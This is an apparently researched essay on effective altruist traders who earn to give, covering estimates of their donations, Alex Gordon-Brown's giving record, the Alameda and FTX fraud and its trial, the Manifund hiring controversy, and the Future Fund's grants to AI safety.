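The surveys don't separate traders from other donors, so traders' giving has to be estimated from rough inputs. The 2024 survey had about 312 respondents who were earning to give. The 80,000 Hours study suggests that one in ten people earning to give has the earning power of a trader, though some of these may have been entrepreneurs. Between 20% and 40% of people earning to give may answer the survey.

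The figures for donations come from two traders. The anonymous trader in the study gave about $105,000 a year in his first three years and expected to give about $500,000 a year in the next three. Alex Gordon-Brown, a London trader whose career has the fullest public record, gave about $200,000 a year with his wife over a decade.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents earning to give | 312 | 312 | 312 |
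| Proportion who are traders | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Proportion of such people who answer the survey | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Traders in the movement | 39 | 104 | 234 |
| Average gift per trader per year | $100,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Total per year | $4 million | $21 million | $117 million |

The range is wide because the errors multiply, but other figures help to narrow it. Fourteen respondents to the 2020 survey earned more than $500,000, and they gave 41% of the reported total. Rethink Priorities guessed that all effective altruists who were not billionaires gave about $43.6 million a year. If high earners supplied 41% of that as well, they gave about $18 million, and not all of them were traders. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated at about that time that the movement gave $420 million a year, of which 60% went through Open Philanthropy. The high case would make up 70% of the remaining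 40%, which is hard to believe. A total between $10 million and $40 million a year is more plausible than either extreme.

Only a small part of this would have gone to AI safety. About a fifth of the 2020 respondents said where any of their money went. They gave $3.1 million to global poverty, animals, the movement itself and long-term causes including AI, with 13.5% going to long-term causes. If traders divided their money in the same way, the middle estimate implies that they gave a little under $3 million a year to long-term causes. But traders may differ from other donors, and one trader with a strong interest in AI could double that figure. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund granted about $3.9 million a year on average by Lundin's total, some of it from Open Philanthropy.

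### What traders earn

According to 80,000 Hours, pay in trading starts at $100,000 to $300,000 a year, can reach $1 million within a couple of years at the best firms, and can eventually pass $10 million for partners. It says only a few firms, such as Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and D. E. Shaw, offer a fast route to seven figures without a graduate degree. Traders often work 45 to 60 hours a week, fewer than junior investment bankers.

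Other accounts give similar figures. In *Understanding Jane Street* (2022), the finance writer Byrne Hobart put starting pay at the firm at up to $425,000 and intern pay at a reported $16,500 a month. According to the notes to a 2017 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Alex Gordon-Brown on making millions for charity each year*, pay levels off after five to ten years at between $300,000 and $10 million a year. These figures come from careers advisers and a newsletter, and they describe people who did well enough to stay.

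80,000 Hours' career average of $1 million a year also does not show how unevenly firms distribute pay. If nine traders earn $400,000 each and one earns $6.4 million, the average is $1 million, but nine of the ten earn less than half that. A student who plans to give half the average, $500,000 a year, will usually fall short.

Gordon-Brown has said that he and his wife gave away £1.5 million over ten years, which was 46% of their gross income. They must therefore have earned about £3.3 million, or £330,000 a year (around $440,000 at the exchange rates he used), mostly from his job. That puts them in the top 1% of British households, but is well below 80,000 Hours' average. His first years of work and a bad period in 2018 pull the figure down, but most careers include similar periods.

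### How recruits reached the firms

Many of the early traders in the movement first came across the argument for earning to give at university. Matt Wage, a student at Princeton, calculated that someone who gave a tenth of an average income to a highly effective charity could save about a hundred lives over a career. He compared this to running into a burning building, kicking open a door and letting a hundred people out. His final-year thesis won the philosophy department's prize, and Oxford offered him a postgraduate place. He went to a trading firm on Wall Street instead, and later helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund. His career fits MacAskill's 2013 description of a student who went to Jane Street and gave away half his income.

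His calculation shows why the job looked so attractive. If an average income is $50,000, his imaginary donor gives $5,000 a year. A trader who earns $1 million a year and donates half would give a hundred times as much and, at the same cost per life, save 10,000 people. This assumes that charities can keep saving lives at that price and that the trader will still want to donate in twenty years.

80,000 Hours did much of the persuading in person. According to its study, Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been considering politics, journalism and academia. Talks with staff and lectures on the core ideas persuaded him, and the 80,000 Hours community helped him find his internship at a trading firm. Andrew Farmer, also from MIT, had offers from software and trading companies. After a discussion with someone from 80,000 Hours and some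 career coaching, he chose trading and intended to give away more than half his income. The anonymous trader had considered becoming a doctor or a mathematics professor, and the organisation's founders advised him over several months.

The organisation later offered this help more widely. According to the page for the Gordon-Brown episode of its podcast, 80,000 Hours offers free coaching and introductions to mentors, and its staff are headhunting for trading roles. Traders also recruited donors. For example, the anonymous trader helped convince a recently retired partner of his firm to fund 80,000 Hours.

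It is harder to say how much of this giving would have happened without 80,000 Hours. The ten people in its sample credited it with about 30% of their donations on average. Its staff estimated a smaller share, £50,000 of the £300,000 that the 39 had given. Students good enough for Jane Street had other ways of hearing about the firm, and the movement may have mainly given them a reason to donate their earnings.

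Mathematics camps and contests brought some of the same people together even earlier. Bankman-Fried went to Canada/USA Mathcamp, a summer programme for students who enjoy hard problems, as a teenager. In 2012 people close to the rationalist community started SPARC, a camp that taught mathematically gifted teenagers about probability and decision-making. Trading firms want similar students because they test for the skills that contest problems require. Gordon-Brown said in 2017 that the firms look for evidence of problem-solving or analytical thinking, and that recruits can learn to program on the job.

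Poker is relevant to trading because it rewards people who know how sure they are. Hobart describes a test in which Jane Street gave each intern 100 poker chips and had them spend half a day answering brainteasers and betting on their answers. One question apparently had them bet on how long they would take to solve it. The winners got job offers.

Suppose, to see what such a test picks up, that the bets pay even money and that two interns each get 12 out of 20 answers right. The first knows that she is right 60% of the time. Under the Kelly rule she stakes 20% of her chips on each answer (twice 0.6, minus one) and ends with

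100 × 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 150 chips.

The second intern is just as good at the puzzles but thinks he is right 80% of the time, so he stakes 60% and ends with

100 × 1.6¹² × 0.4⁸ ≈ 18 chips.

Both have the same ability, and the difference comes entirely from how well they judge it, a skill psychologists call calibration. Hobart thinks the firm also wants to screen out people who would risk everything on a bet because its expected value is high, since no trade justifies losing the whole bankroll. Bankman-Fried, who interned at Jane Street and worked there for three years, later came close to defending that kind of bet on behalf of altruists.

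Rationalists value calibration too. Members of the forum LessWrong practise putting numbers on their beliefs and changing them when new evidence arrives. A market maker has to do both for a living, because any customer who accepts a price may know something the firm doesn't. Someone who enjoyed this on the forum would probably enjoy the job, and might meet like-minded colleagues.

A trader finds out quickly, often on the same day, whether a judgement was right, while a donor who funds research on AI risk may never find out. A good trading record is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about AI safety grants. Gordon-Brown thinks the general standard of reasoning is lower in the movement than at work.

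### Alex Gordon-Brown's ten years

In 2010 Gordon-Brown watched a political programme in which Toby Ord explained that he gave away everything he earned above £18,000 a year. Gordon-Brown thought Ord was a nice man whose idea would never catch on. Two years later he did an internship in finance and raised his estimate of what he could earn from about £50,000 to £200,000 a year. He graduated in 2013 and took the Giving What We Can pledge, promising 20% of his income instead of the usual 10%.

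By the time of the 2017 interview, Gordon-Brown had spent three and a half years as a quantitative trader in London and had given away hundreds of thousands of pounds. He thought it highly likely that his work was good for the world, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, was inclined to agree, but less confidently. Gordon-Brown had been one of 80,000 Hours' larger donors in 2014, when he and his wife Denise supplied, from memory, more than 15% of its budget. The interview was still informative, but 80,000 Hours was presenting one of its own funders as an example to others.

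In 2023 he looked back on the decade. Of the couple's £3.3 million, roughly £1.5 million had gone to donations, £700,000 to tax, £550,000 to spending and £550,000 to savings. About half the donations went to global poverty, 45% to building the effective altruism community and 5% to everything else. Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, the Against Malaria Foundation and funds that GiveWell manages had each received close to £250,000.

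Gordon-Brown was a trader from the movement, but almost none of the money he gave went to AI safety. The exception in this list is 80,000 Hours, which later made AI safety a priority.

One trader who earns to give says the job was no sacrifice. He doubts that even one in five people who earn to give would prefer more meaningful work, though critics often imagine that they would. He likes the puzzles and the people, and says the work resembles what he does for fun, playing games and looking for inconsistencies in what others believe. Before he heard of earning to give, he thought he had to choose between useful work that would make him miserable and finance, which he would enjoy but which seemed worthless. Another trader replied that he himself was "earning and giving" rather than earning to give, because he would have been a trader anyway. The second trader is right under the strict definition,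 but his donations are worth the same either way.

In 2013 the columnist David Brooks warned that a young idealist in finance would slowly become "more hedge fund, less malaria". Gordon-Brown did spend more over the years, largely because he now had a wife and three children. His household earned as much as the top 1% in Britain but lived like one around the 90th percentile. He thinks he would have given much less without other effective altruists, whose approval made him feel less odd for giving.

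The movement later made giving harder for him as its leaders came to believe that they needed people more than money and, he felt, treated earning to give as increasingly strange. He said that some of the organisations that cited his donations when critics attacked the movement had spent years trying to persuade him to stop earning to give or to stop supporting GiveWell's charities. He believes that around 2021 he partly gave in to the thought that if nobody wanted his money he might as well keep it, and he distanced himself somewhat from the community to recover his motivation. Advice that a field needs people more than money can therefore reduce donations to it, even from people who never change jobs.

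He also burned out in 2018, when he had four difficulties at once, each of which he could probably have managed alone. The burnout did lasting damage to his income, and he now regards burning out as extremely expensive because it can change the course of a career. Afterwards he saved more, partly to cover several months' expenses and partly because he wouldn't have felt able to accept a pay cut of well over half without a large reserve.

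Gordon-Brown's *AMA* (2024), a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, came a year after the review. Asked which of his gifts had done the most good, he chose a 2014 donation to 80,000 Hours and a 2015 donation to Charity Science, a small organisation that developed into AIM, which helps people to start charities. He believed that he had again supplied more than 15% of the budget at Charity Science. Organisations were so short of money then that MacAskill had lent the Centre for Effective Altruism his life savings of £7,000 to help pay its staff. These are Gordon-Brown's own judgements, and both organisations might have found the money elsewhere.

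His choices since then show that not every trader wants the "angel donor" role that 80,000 Hours suggests to them. He spends about 50 hours a year deciding where to give and mostly supports established institutions. He thinks the movement's habit of giving one-off grants to promising individuals is fairly dysfunctional, because funders spend a lot of time on evaluation and recipients get less security than most contractors. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in such grants.

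He gives soon after he earns because he thinks the chance each year that his values will drift is higher than the return he could expect from shares after inflation. If, for example, shares return 5% a year and a donor has a 7% chance each year of losing interest, £100 kept for ten years grows to £163, but the chance that the donor will still give it away is only 48%, so the expected donation is £79.

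### Leaving trading and giving less

Some people moved from earning to give into the kind of work they had meant to fund. Adam Gleave appears in the 80,000 Hours study as a computer science student at Cambridge who had accepted an internship in quantitative trading and planned to donate, possibly to organisations that work on existential risk. He instead went into AI research and co-founded FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. Ben West, who had earned to give as a company founder, spent a couple of months at Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and later joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do. By his account, some people invest a great deal of time and money in a venture to fund their giving and end up with almost nothing to donate.

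Leaving trading early costs the field fewer donations than it might seem, because an intern who chooses research gives up donations he might never have made, while a senior trader gives up a proven income. Gordon-Brown said in 2024 that he might take a more useful job for about £45,000 a year if everything else were in its favour, but that in practice he would expect to need 125% to 250% of that. At his household's earlier rate of giving, the move would cost charities roughly £150,000 a year.

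The pattern also appears outside finance. Peter Hurford, another of the ten in the 80,000 Hours sample, thought in 2014 that he might retire early to work for effective altruist organisations, and was soon helping to run the EA Survey. Kaufman, in *AMA*, reports that he and his wife gave $2.1 million while he was earning to give. He wasn't a trader, but his thirteen-year record is one of the few other long ones.

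People who simply stop giving are harder to trace, but surveys of those who have publicly pledged to give offer some evidence. Among respondents to the 2020 survey who had ever taken the Giving What We Can pledge and reported their donations, fewer than half had given 10% of their income in the previous year. Some had only just signed, so this overstates the failures, but in earlier surveys too only about half of pledgers gave that much. The true share who keep the pledge could be lower if people who have broken it are less likely to respond.

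Surveys that follow the same people over time can still miss those who stop giving. Thomas tracked 184 respondents across several surveys and found that their donations grew steadily, but pointed out that people who stop giving may also stop answering. If 15% of donors gave up every year, only about 20 out of 100 would still be giving after ten years. A ten-year review would almost certainly come from one of those 20, and readers who saw only these reviews would think that earning to give was easy to sustain. The actual rate could be much lower than 15%, but the reviews can't settle this because survivors' accounts would look much the same either way.

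Gordon-Brown makes a similar point. He says that plenty of effective altruists have burned out and that most of them prefer to forget it, and he warns readers to think about who is successful enough to be heard and what such people choose to discuss. His story shows that a trader gave away nearly half his household's income for ten years, and what it felt like, but not how many of the students who started with him did the same. Nor can it show what he would otherwise have done with the money, though he believes he would have retired young.

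Organisations add further selection when they choose which careers to publicise. According to his entry in the 2014 study, Bankman-Fried had not yet donated anything. He intended to give about $100,000 over the next three years and then, if he didn't burn out, about $1 million a year. 80,000 Hours highlighted him on its website as a positive example of an ambitious career until November 2022.

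## Alameda Research and FTX in court records and reporting

By 2022 Bankman-Fried was spending more on grants, election campaigns and stakes in technology companies than any trader's salary could support, and much of the money belonged to FTX's customers. The evidence for the later years is strong because it consists largely of sworn testimony and company records. The early years are less certain, and the fullest account of them is Michael Lewis's biography *Going Infinite* (2023), which several reviewers thought too sympathetic to Bankman-Fried.

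### From MIT to Jane Street

In 2012 MacAskill visited Cambridge, Massachusetts, to interest students in earning to give, and had lunch with Bankman-Fried, who was studying at MIT. Bankman-Fried was a vegan who cared most about animals on factory farms and had thought of working for an animal charity. MacAskill suggested that someone so good at mathematics could help animals more by earning a lot and funding other people's work. According to The Standard, Bankman-Fried later said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away.

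He interned at Jane Street in the summer of 2013 and worked there full-time from 2014 to 2017. According to Lewis, the firm paid him $300,000 for his first year and $600,000 for his second, and was about to pay him $1 million for his third. He said he gave away about half of what he earned, mostly to animal charities and the movement's own organisations. Half of the first two years' pay would be $450,000, more than four times what he had told 80,000 Hours to expect over three years. If this is right, he was then a clear example of earning to give, and one of the more generous.

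### Alameda, 2017–2018

Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in 2017 and worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a board member until 2019. In November 2017 he founded Alameda Research in Berkeley, California, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been running the Centre. Most of the early staff were effective altruists who meant to donate their profits. They included Gary Wang, Bankman-Fried's friend from Mathcamp and former roommate at MIT, and Nishad Singh, a friend of his younger brother. Caroline Ellison, a trader he knew from Jane Street, joined in 2018.

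Alameda's early profits came from arbitrage. In the winter of 2017–18, bitcoin sold for roughly 10% more in Japan than in the United States. If a coin costs $10,000 in one country and $11,000 in the other, a firm with $1 million can buy 100 coins, sell them abroad and make $100,000 before costs. It can repeat the trade once a bank has converted the yen to dollars and sent them home. The gap was a hundred times as wide as in the earlier fund-share example because few firms could persuade banks to move the money.

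The profit from a trade like this depends on how much capital the firm can put in, so Alameda borrowed from rich members of the movement. Jaan Tallinn, whose money now supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lent it roughly $100 million in ether, a cryptocurrency, according to the news site Semafor. A bank would have been very unlikely to lend that much to a firm a few months old run by a 25-year-old.

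In early 2018, about $4 million of the cryptocurrency XRP went missing between exchanges. Lewis reports that Bankman-Fried put the chance of finding it at 80% and wanted to count it in the accounts at 80% of its value. His colleagues thought they should tell the lenders the money was lost. The 80% estimate was defensible, and the tokens eventually turned up. But lenders need to know what a firm actually holds, and Alameda's records were too poor to show it.

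In April 2018 Mac Aulay, the other managers and about half the staff resigned. She later said that concerns about risk management and business ethics were part of the reason. Lenders took back most of their money, and by Lewis's account Alameda's trading capital fell from about $170 million to $40 million. Most of the people on both sides of the split were effective altruists.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

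Bankman-Fried opened FTX in Hong Kong in 2019 and later moved it to the Bahamas. Parker (2026) summarised the trial evidence in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* for the federal court that heard the appeal. After a conviction, appeal judges read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, but Parker notes that Bankman-Fried did not seriously contest most of it. By 2022, FTX's customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion of cryptocurrency a day, some of them with borrowed money. Alameda was both the largest customer and the main market maker, so Bankman-Fried controlled the exchange and its biggest trader.

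One way deposits reached Alameda was by wire transfer. In its early days FTX had trouble opening bank accounts, so it told customers to wire dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. If a customer wired $1,000, FTX's website showed a balance of $1,000, Alameda's bank held the cash, and an internal ledger recorded that Alameda owed FTX $1,000. The customer would still see the same balance if Alameda spent the cash. The debt in that ledger eventually reached about $8 billion.

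The other way was through FTX's software. When an ordinary customer borrowed to trade, FTX demanded collateral and automatically sold the customer's holdings if the collateral ran short. Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote secret exceptions for Alameda into the code. Alameda could let its balance fall below zero and keep withdrawing, up to a limit that rose to $65 billion, far more than the firm was ever worth. A market maker may reasonably have a credit line, as the defence argued, but one of that size had to come out of other customers' deposits. Bankman-Fried was publicly promising that FTX kept those deposits safe and did not invest them.

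The most damaging transfers came in 2022. Alameda's assets were mostly cryptocurrencies, and as prices fell its net worth dropped from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022. Ellison, then Alameda's chief executive, testified that when lenders began to recall their loans, Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money. She also said that he had her send one lender a false balance sheet that made Alameda look richer than it was.

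### What the money bought

Besides repaying lenders, Alameda used customers' money for investments, political donations and property. Singh, who ran FTX's engineering, said he often complained about the sums spent on buildings, celebrity endorsements and stadium deals. He also admitted signing blank cheques so that political donations would appear to come from him. The investments included a $500 million stake in Anthropic. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that Bankman-Fried was illegally using customers' money for many other bets at the time.

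The Future Fund's charitable grants came to around $100 million, a little over 1% of the roughly $8 billion that customers lost. Prosecutors put the political donations at more than $100 million.

The lawyers and accountants who took over the bankrupt companies found almost no financial controls. Their first interim report, in April 2023, described a group that held billions of dollars but kept many of its accounts in small-business software and approved expenses with emojis in chat messages. In one message, Bankman-Fried called Alameda unauditable and joked about coming across $50 million that the staff had lost track of. Robert Cleary, the bankruptcy court's independent examiner, reported in May 2024 that FTX had paid more than $25 million to settle with whistleblowers, who had evidently seen problems before the public did.

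Bankman-Fried's claim that he lost track of the money is consistent with the poor records but not with other witnesses' testimony. Singh said Bankman-Fried was unsurprised to hear that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX. Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him to think of legal justifications for the missing money and showed no surprise when Sun said the facts did not support any.

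### November 2022

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a version of Alameda's balance sheet showing assets of $14.6 billion, more than a third of them in FTT, a token FTX had created. FTT was valuable only while people trusted FTX, so a reserve held in FTT would shrink just when customers wanted their money back. The price of another company's shares would not necessarily have fallen at the same time.

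Four days later Changpeng Zhao, who ran the rival exchange Binance, announced that he would sell his FTT. Customers withdrew billions of dollars. On 7 November Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that FTX and its assets were fine. Wang testified that this was false because FTX could not cover the withdrawals. Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had believed Alameda was still worth about $10 billion, and that he deleted the message when he learned that its value had fallen almost to zero.

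FTX stopped withdrawals on 8 November. Binance offered to consider buying the company, looked at its finances and dropped the idea the next day. Ellison then told Alameda's staff at a secretly recorded meeting that the firm had repaid its loans with customers' deposits. Christian Drappi, an engineer at the meeting, testified that when staff asked who had decided this, she answered that Sam had. The recording matters because she spoke before prosecutors had charged anybody, when she had no plea agreement to protect. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

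### The verdict and the sentence

A jury in Manhattan convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023, after a four-week trial. Two counts were for wire fraud, against FTX's customers and Alameda's lenders, and two were for conspiring to commit it. The other three were for conspiring to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering.

Ellison, Wang and Singh had pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried under cooperation agreements. Cooperating witnesses can expect shorter sentences, which gives them a reason to blame the defendant. Ellison later received two years in prison, while Wang and Singh received no prison time. But their accounts matched each other, the computer code and the recording, and Bankman-Fried's testimony didn't explain away this evidence. He said that he had defrauded nobody and that his biggest mistake was not appointing a risk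 management team.

In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. JURIST's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years prison* reports that prosecutors had asked for 40 years and that the defence thought five to six appropriate. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. According to AP (2026), he also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied on the witness stand. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) announced that Kaplan ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion, the sum of those losses, and let the government use whatever it recovered to compensate victims.

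### The appeal and the request for a pardon

On appeal, Bankman-Fried's main argument was that FTX was short of cash but not insolvent. He said its investments would eventually have repaid everyone, and that Kaplan had wrongly kept the evidence for this from the jury. Some investments did become very valuable, especially the Anthropic stake. The appeals court rejected the argument on 12 June 2026. It relied on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kousisis v. United States*, which held that a person who lies to obtain someone's money commits fraud even without meaning to cause a loss. Parker added that the wire fraud law covers taking money temporarily, so the crime was complete once the money reached Alameda.

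Secretly betting a customer's money can harm the customer even when the bet makes money on average. Suppose a firm stakes a customer's $100 on a bet with a 70% chance of doubling it and a 30% chance of losing it all. The average outcome is $140, a total gain of $40. But the customer gets back $100 at most, and nothing if the bet loses, so the deposit is now worth only $70 on average. The firm gains $70 on average without risking its own money. Even if the bet wins and the customer is repaid, the customer has carried a risk without agreeing to it or being paid for it.

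Bankman-Fried also complained that Kaplan had restricted what he could say about the involvement of FTX's lawyers. Defendants can argue that they relied in good faith on legal advice if they told their lawyers everything relevant. White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, explains that Kaplan first heard this testimony without the jury. In most of it, Bankman-Fried either admitted he hadn't told the lawyers the full story or said he couldn't remember.

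In April 2026 Bankman-Fried asked to withdraw his motion for a new trial because, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*, he did not expect a fair hearing from Kaplan, who denied the motion the same month. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and the forfeiture, according to *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* (Varona, 2026). White had already rated his chances there as slim.

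Bankman-Fried has also asked President Trump for a pardon, but the kind he requested takes effect after a sentence ends, so it would restore rights such as voting without releasing him early (Delouya, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Trump for a pardon*). Trump had said in January that he would not pardon him, and in July the Senate passed a resolution opposing clemency (Keely, 2026, *Senate Unanimously Opposes SBF's Quest For Clemency*). Bankman-Fried's projected release date is 2044, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*.

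### Did effective altruist ideas contribute?

The best evidence that they did comes from Ellison. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions only by their total consequences. He thought utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing had failed, she said, and that the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. He also told her he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world if the other result made it more than twice as good. She said that working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". She had an interest in giving this account, but he had publicly defended much the same bet months before the collapse.

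Others see FTX as an ordinary fraud with an unusual cover story. Gerald Cotten ran the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX until his death in 2018, and the Ontario Securities Commission later found that he had gambled away customers' deposits and spent some of them on himself. Cotten didn't need a moral philosophy to do this, and neither does any trader with access to deposits, who keeps the winnings and shares the losses. No BS Bitcoin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud* quotes Kaplan as saying that Bankman-Fried knew his conduct was criminal and regretted only "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", which is a kind of bet any calculating criminal makes.

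Bankman-Fried gave this view some support. Days after the bankruptcy, he told Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had known him through the movement, in messages that much of his talk about ethics had been a game people play to be liked. He later said he had meant corporate displays of virtue, not his commitment to giving. The messages are hard to interpret because he was angry and apparently did not expect her to publish them. His giving at Jane Street, when he was neither famous nor rich, is difficult to explain as a performance.

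The 2018 split is better evidence about the causes of the fraud than Kaplan's description of Bankman-Fried's character or Bankman-Fried's own. Mac Aulay and her colleagues shared the movement's ideas, faced the same temptations at the same firm, and left over risk and ethics. So the ideas were not enough to produce the fraud, and QuadrigaCX shows that they weren't necessary either. They may still have made it larger, because Bankman-Fried's neutrality about risk gave him little reason to stop betting. A more cautious embezzler might have used Alameda's $40 billion to repay the deposits in 2021 and stopped.

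Alameda's first staff and lenders also came to Bankman-Fried through the effective altruism movement, and they trusted him partly because he said he would give the profits away. Ellison and Singh were committed effective altruists who helped him even when they thought what they were doing was wrong. Singh told the jury that he wanted to resign once he understood the scale of what he had joined, but he stayed. Loyalty to the cause may explain some of this, as may friendship, fear and the prospect of great wealth, but the testimony doesn't show how much each mattered.

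After the collapse, MacAskill said he felt rage at Bankman-Fried and pointed to passages in his own work that reject harmful means to good ends. Even his permissive 2013 argument would not justify stealing deposits. But the movement can fairly be criticized for praising enormous ambition and high risk much more prominently than it discussed audits.

### What leaders had been told

Charlotte Alter's investigation for *Time* in March 2023 found that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried warned the movement's leaders about him in 2018 and 2019, including MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. The complaints covered dishonesty, careless handling of money, refusal to adopt normal business controls and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. MacAskill declined to discuss the details with *Time* while an inquiry was under way. Leaders nevertheless kept working with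 Bankman-Fried, and in 2022 MacAskill reportedly put him in touch with Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter, according to The Standard.

None of those warnings can have concerned the theft of FTX deposits, since FTX did not open until 2019. How much should they have counted? Suppose, with invented figures, that one founder of a cryptocurrency firm in 50 commits a serious fraud, and that complaints like these are five times as likely about a fraudster as about an honest founder. The chance of fraud then rises from 2% to

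(0.02 × 5) ÷ (0.02 × 5 + 0.98) ≈ 9%.

At a probability of one in eleven, it would have been unfair to denounce Bankman-Fried. It would also have been reckless to make him the public face of the movement, or to let charities plan around his money, without first asking for audited accounts and an independent board. The movement's leaders could have asked for both without deciding who was right in the 2018 dispute.

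The charity Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. In December 2023 the charity announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud, but it did not publish the full findings. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, examined how the trustees responded to the collapse and concluded that they had acted properly. Neither result settles the question *Time*'s sources raised about whether leaders should have acted on the complaints, and critics within the movement have continued to ask for a public inquiry into it.

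### Caroline Ellison and Manifund

The question of whom to trust arose again in September 2026, when Manifund, a non-profit website where donors fund charitable projects, many of them in AI safety, announced that it had hired Ellison. She began a trial on 13 July and became a full-time employee on 10 August, according to *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026). For two months she dealt with users under the name "Carol". Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, apologised for the pseudonym but defended using it.

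He argued that Ellison had admitted her crimes, helped creditors recover money and served her sentence, and that Manifund needed capable staff. She had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions worth five or six figures. He also said he felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had given his earlier company its seed funding and paid for the conference where he met his wife. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry and understood why people might not want to work with her.

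Many effective altruists were appalled. In the comments, Cate Hall said the decision showed terrible judgement and would hurt other organisations too. Another reader noted that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. The question was a good one, because believing she deserved a second chance was not enough reason to give her this particular job. Her past was especially relevant to a role at a platform that handles other people's donations.

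The Centre for Effective Altruism's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, responded that Ellison had not done enough to regain the community's trust and that the Centre would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events. Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* reports that Chen was openly wondering whether the hire might force Manifund to close.

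Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Austin, Chen called the Centre's actions entirely reasonable. He said Manifund had about $400,000 in unrestricted funds, enough for three to six months. The FTX estate was suing over a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund, and Chen was considering a large personal donation to help settle the suit. He was also fairly open to returning the whole grant if Manifund could then employ Ellison in a role the community accepted, though he said this depended partly on her plans.

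## FTX's grants to AI safety and the bankruptcy claims on them

The Future Fund made grants for less than nine months. When it stopped in November 2022, some grantees were still waiting for money that would never arrive. Others had received their grants, and often spent them, and learned that FTX's bankruptcy estate might demand the money back. The estate collects what the company owned or can recover and pays it to creditors.

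### How the Future Fund worked

Beckstead, who had earlier worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined them by June 2022. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) said the team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. They hoped to find "massively scalable" projects that could eventually make good use of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They treated 2022 as a year for testing ways to give money away quickly.

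The fund opened a call for applications on 28 February and closed it three weeks later. It received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%. The staff wrote in their June review, FTX Future Fund (2022), that the call had taken about twice as much of their time as they had hoped and had attracted few founders from outside the movement. Most of the applications that interested them came from people already working on these problems. One reader replied that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to develop a proposal. Another, who knew the movement and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, had heard of the fund only in mid-April. The call was therefore a poor test of whether outsiders would apply.

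The staff preferred regranting because, as they explained in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022), large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, while people working in a field may. A regrantor received a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars, found a project and recommended a grant. Staff checked the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours, and the fund then paid the grantee. By June more than 100 people held these budgets, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial.

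The fund paid regrantors more for making more and better grants, and part of their pay depended on whether it later supported projects they had started. It kept their names private. One reader thought a public list would bring them too many requests, and another worried that a grantmaker with a known budget would start to suspect every new acquaintance of wanting money. But secrecy favoured well-connected applicants. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

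The staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, on their own judgement, and that few looked like mistakes. This is weak evidence of quality, because they had designed the programme and the grants were only a few months old. They planned a more systematic review for October, a month before the collapse.

The staff also made a few large grants on their own initiative, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. They were slower to develop prizes. In September the fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about the future of AI. Entries were due in December, but the fund no longer existed by then.

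Grants officers at American universities asked more about the donor than most applicants did. Officers from the University of California's Berkeley, Irvine and Santa Cruz campuses posted questions about the foundation's legal identity under the launch announcement. Irvine had been unable to confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity, which state law and university policy required. The answers would have told grantees which legal entity was paying them, although they would not have exposed the fraud. The payer's identity mattered a great deal once lawyers began to trace the payments.

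### Where the money for AI went

By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The staff's review breaks them down as follows (totals differ slightly from the sums of their parts because of rounding).

| How the fund chose the grants | Grants | Amount | AI grants | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
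| Staff initiative | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

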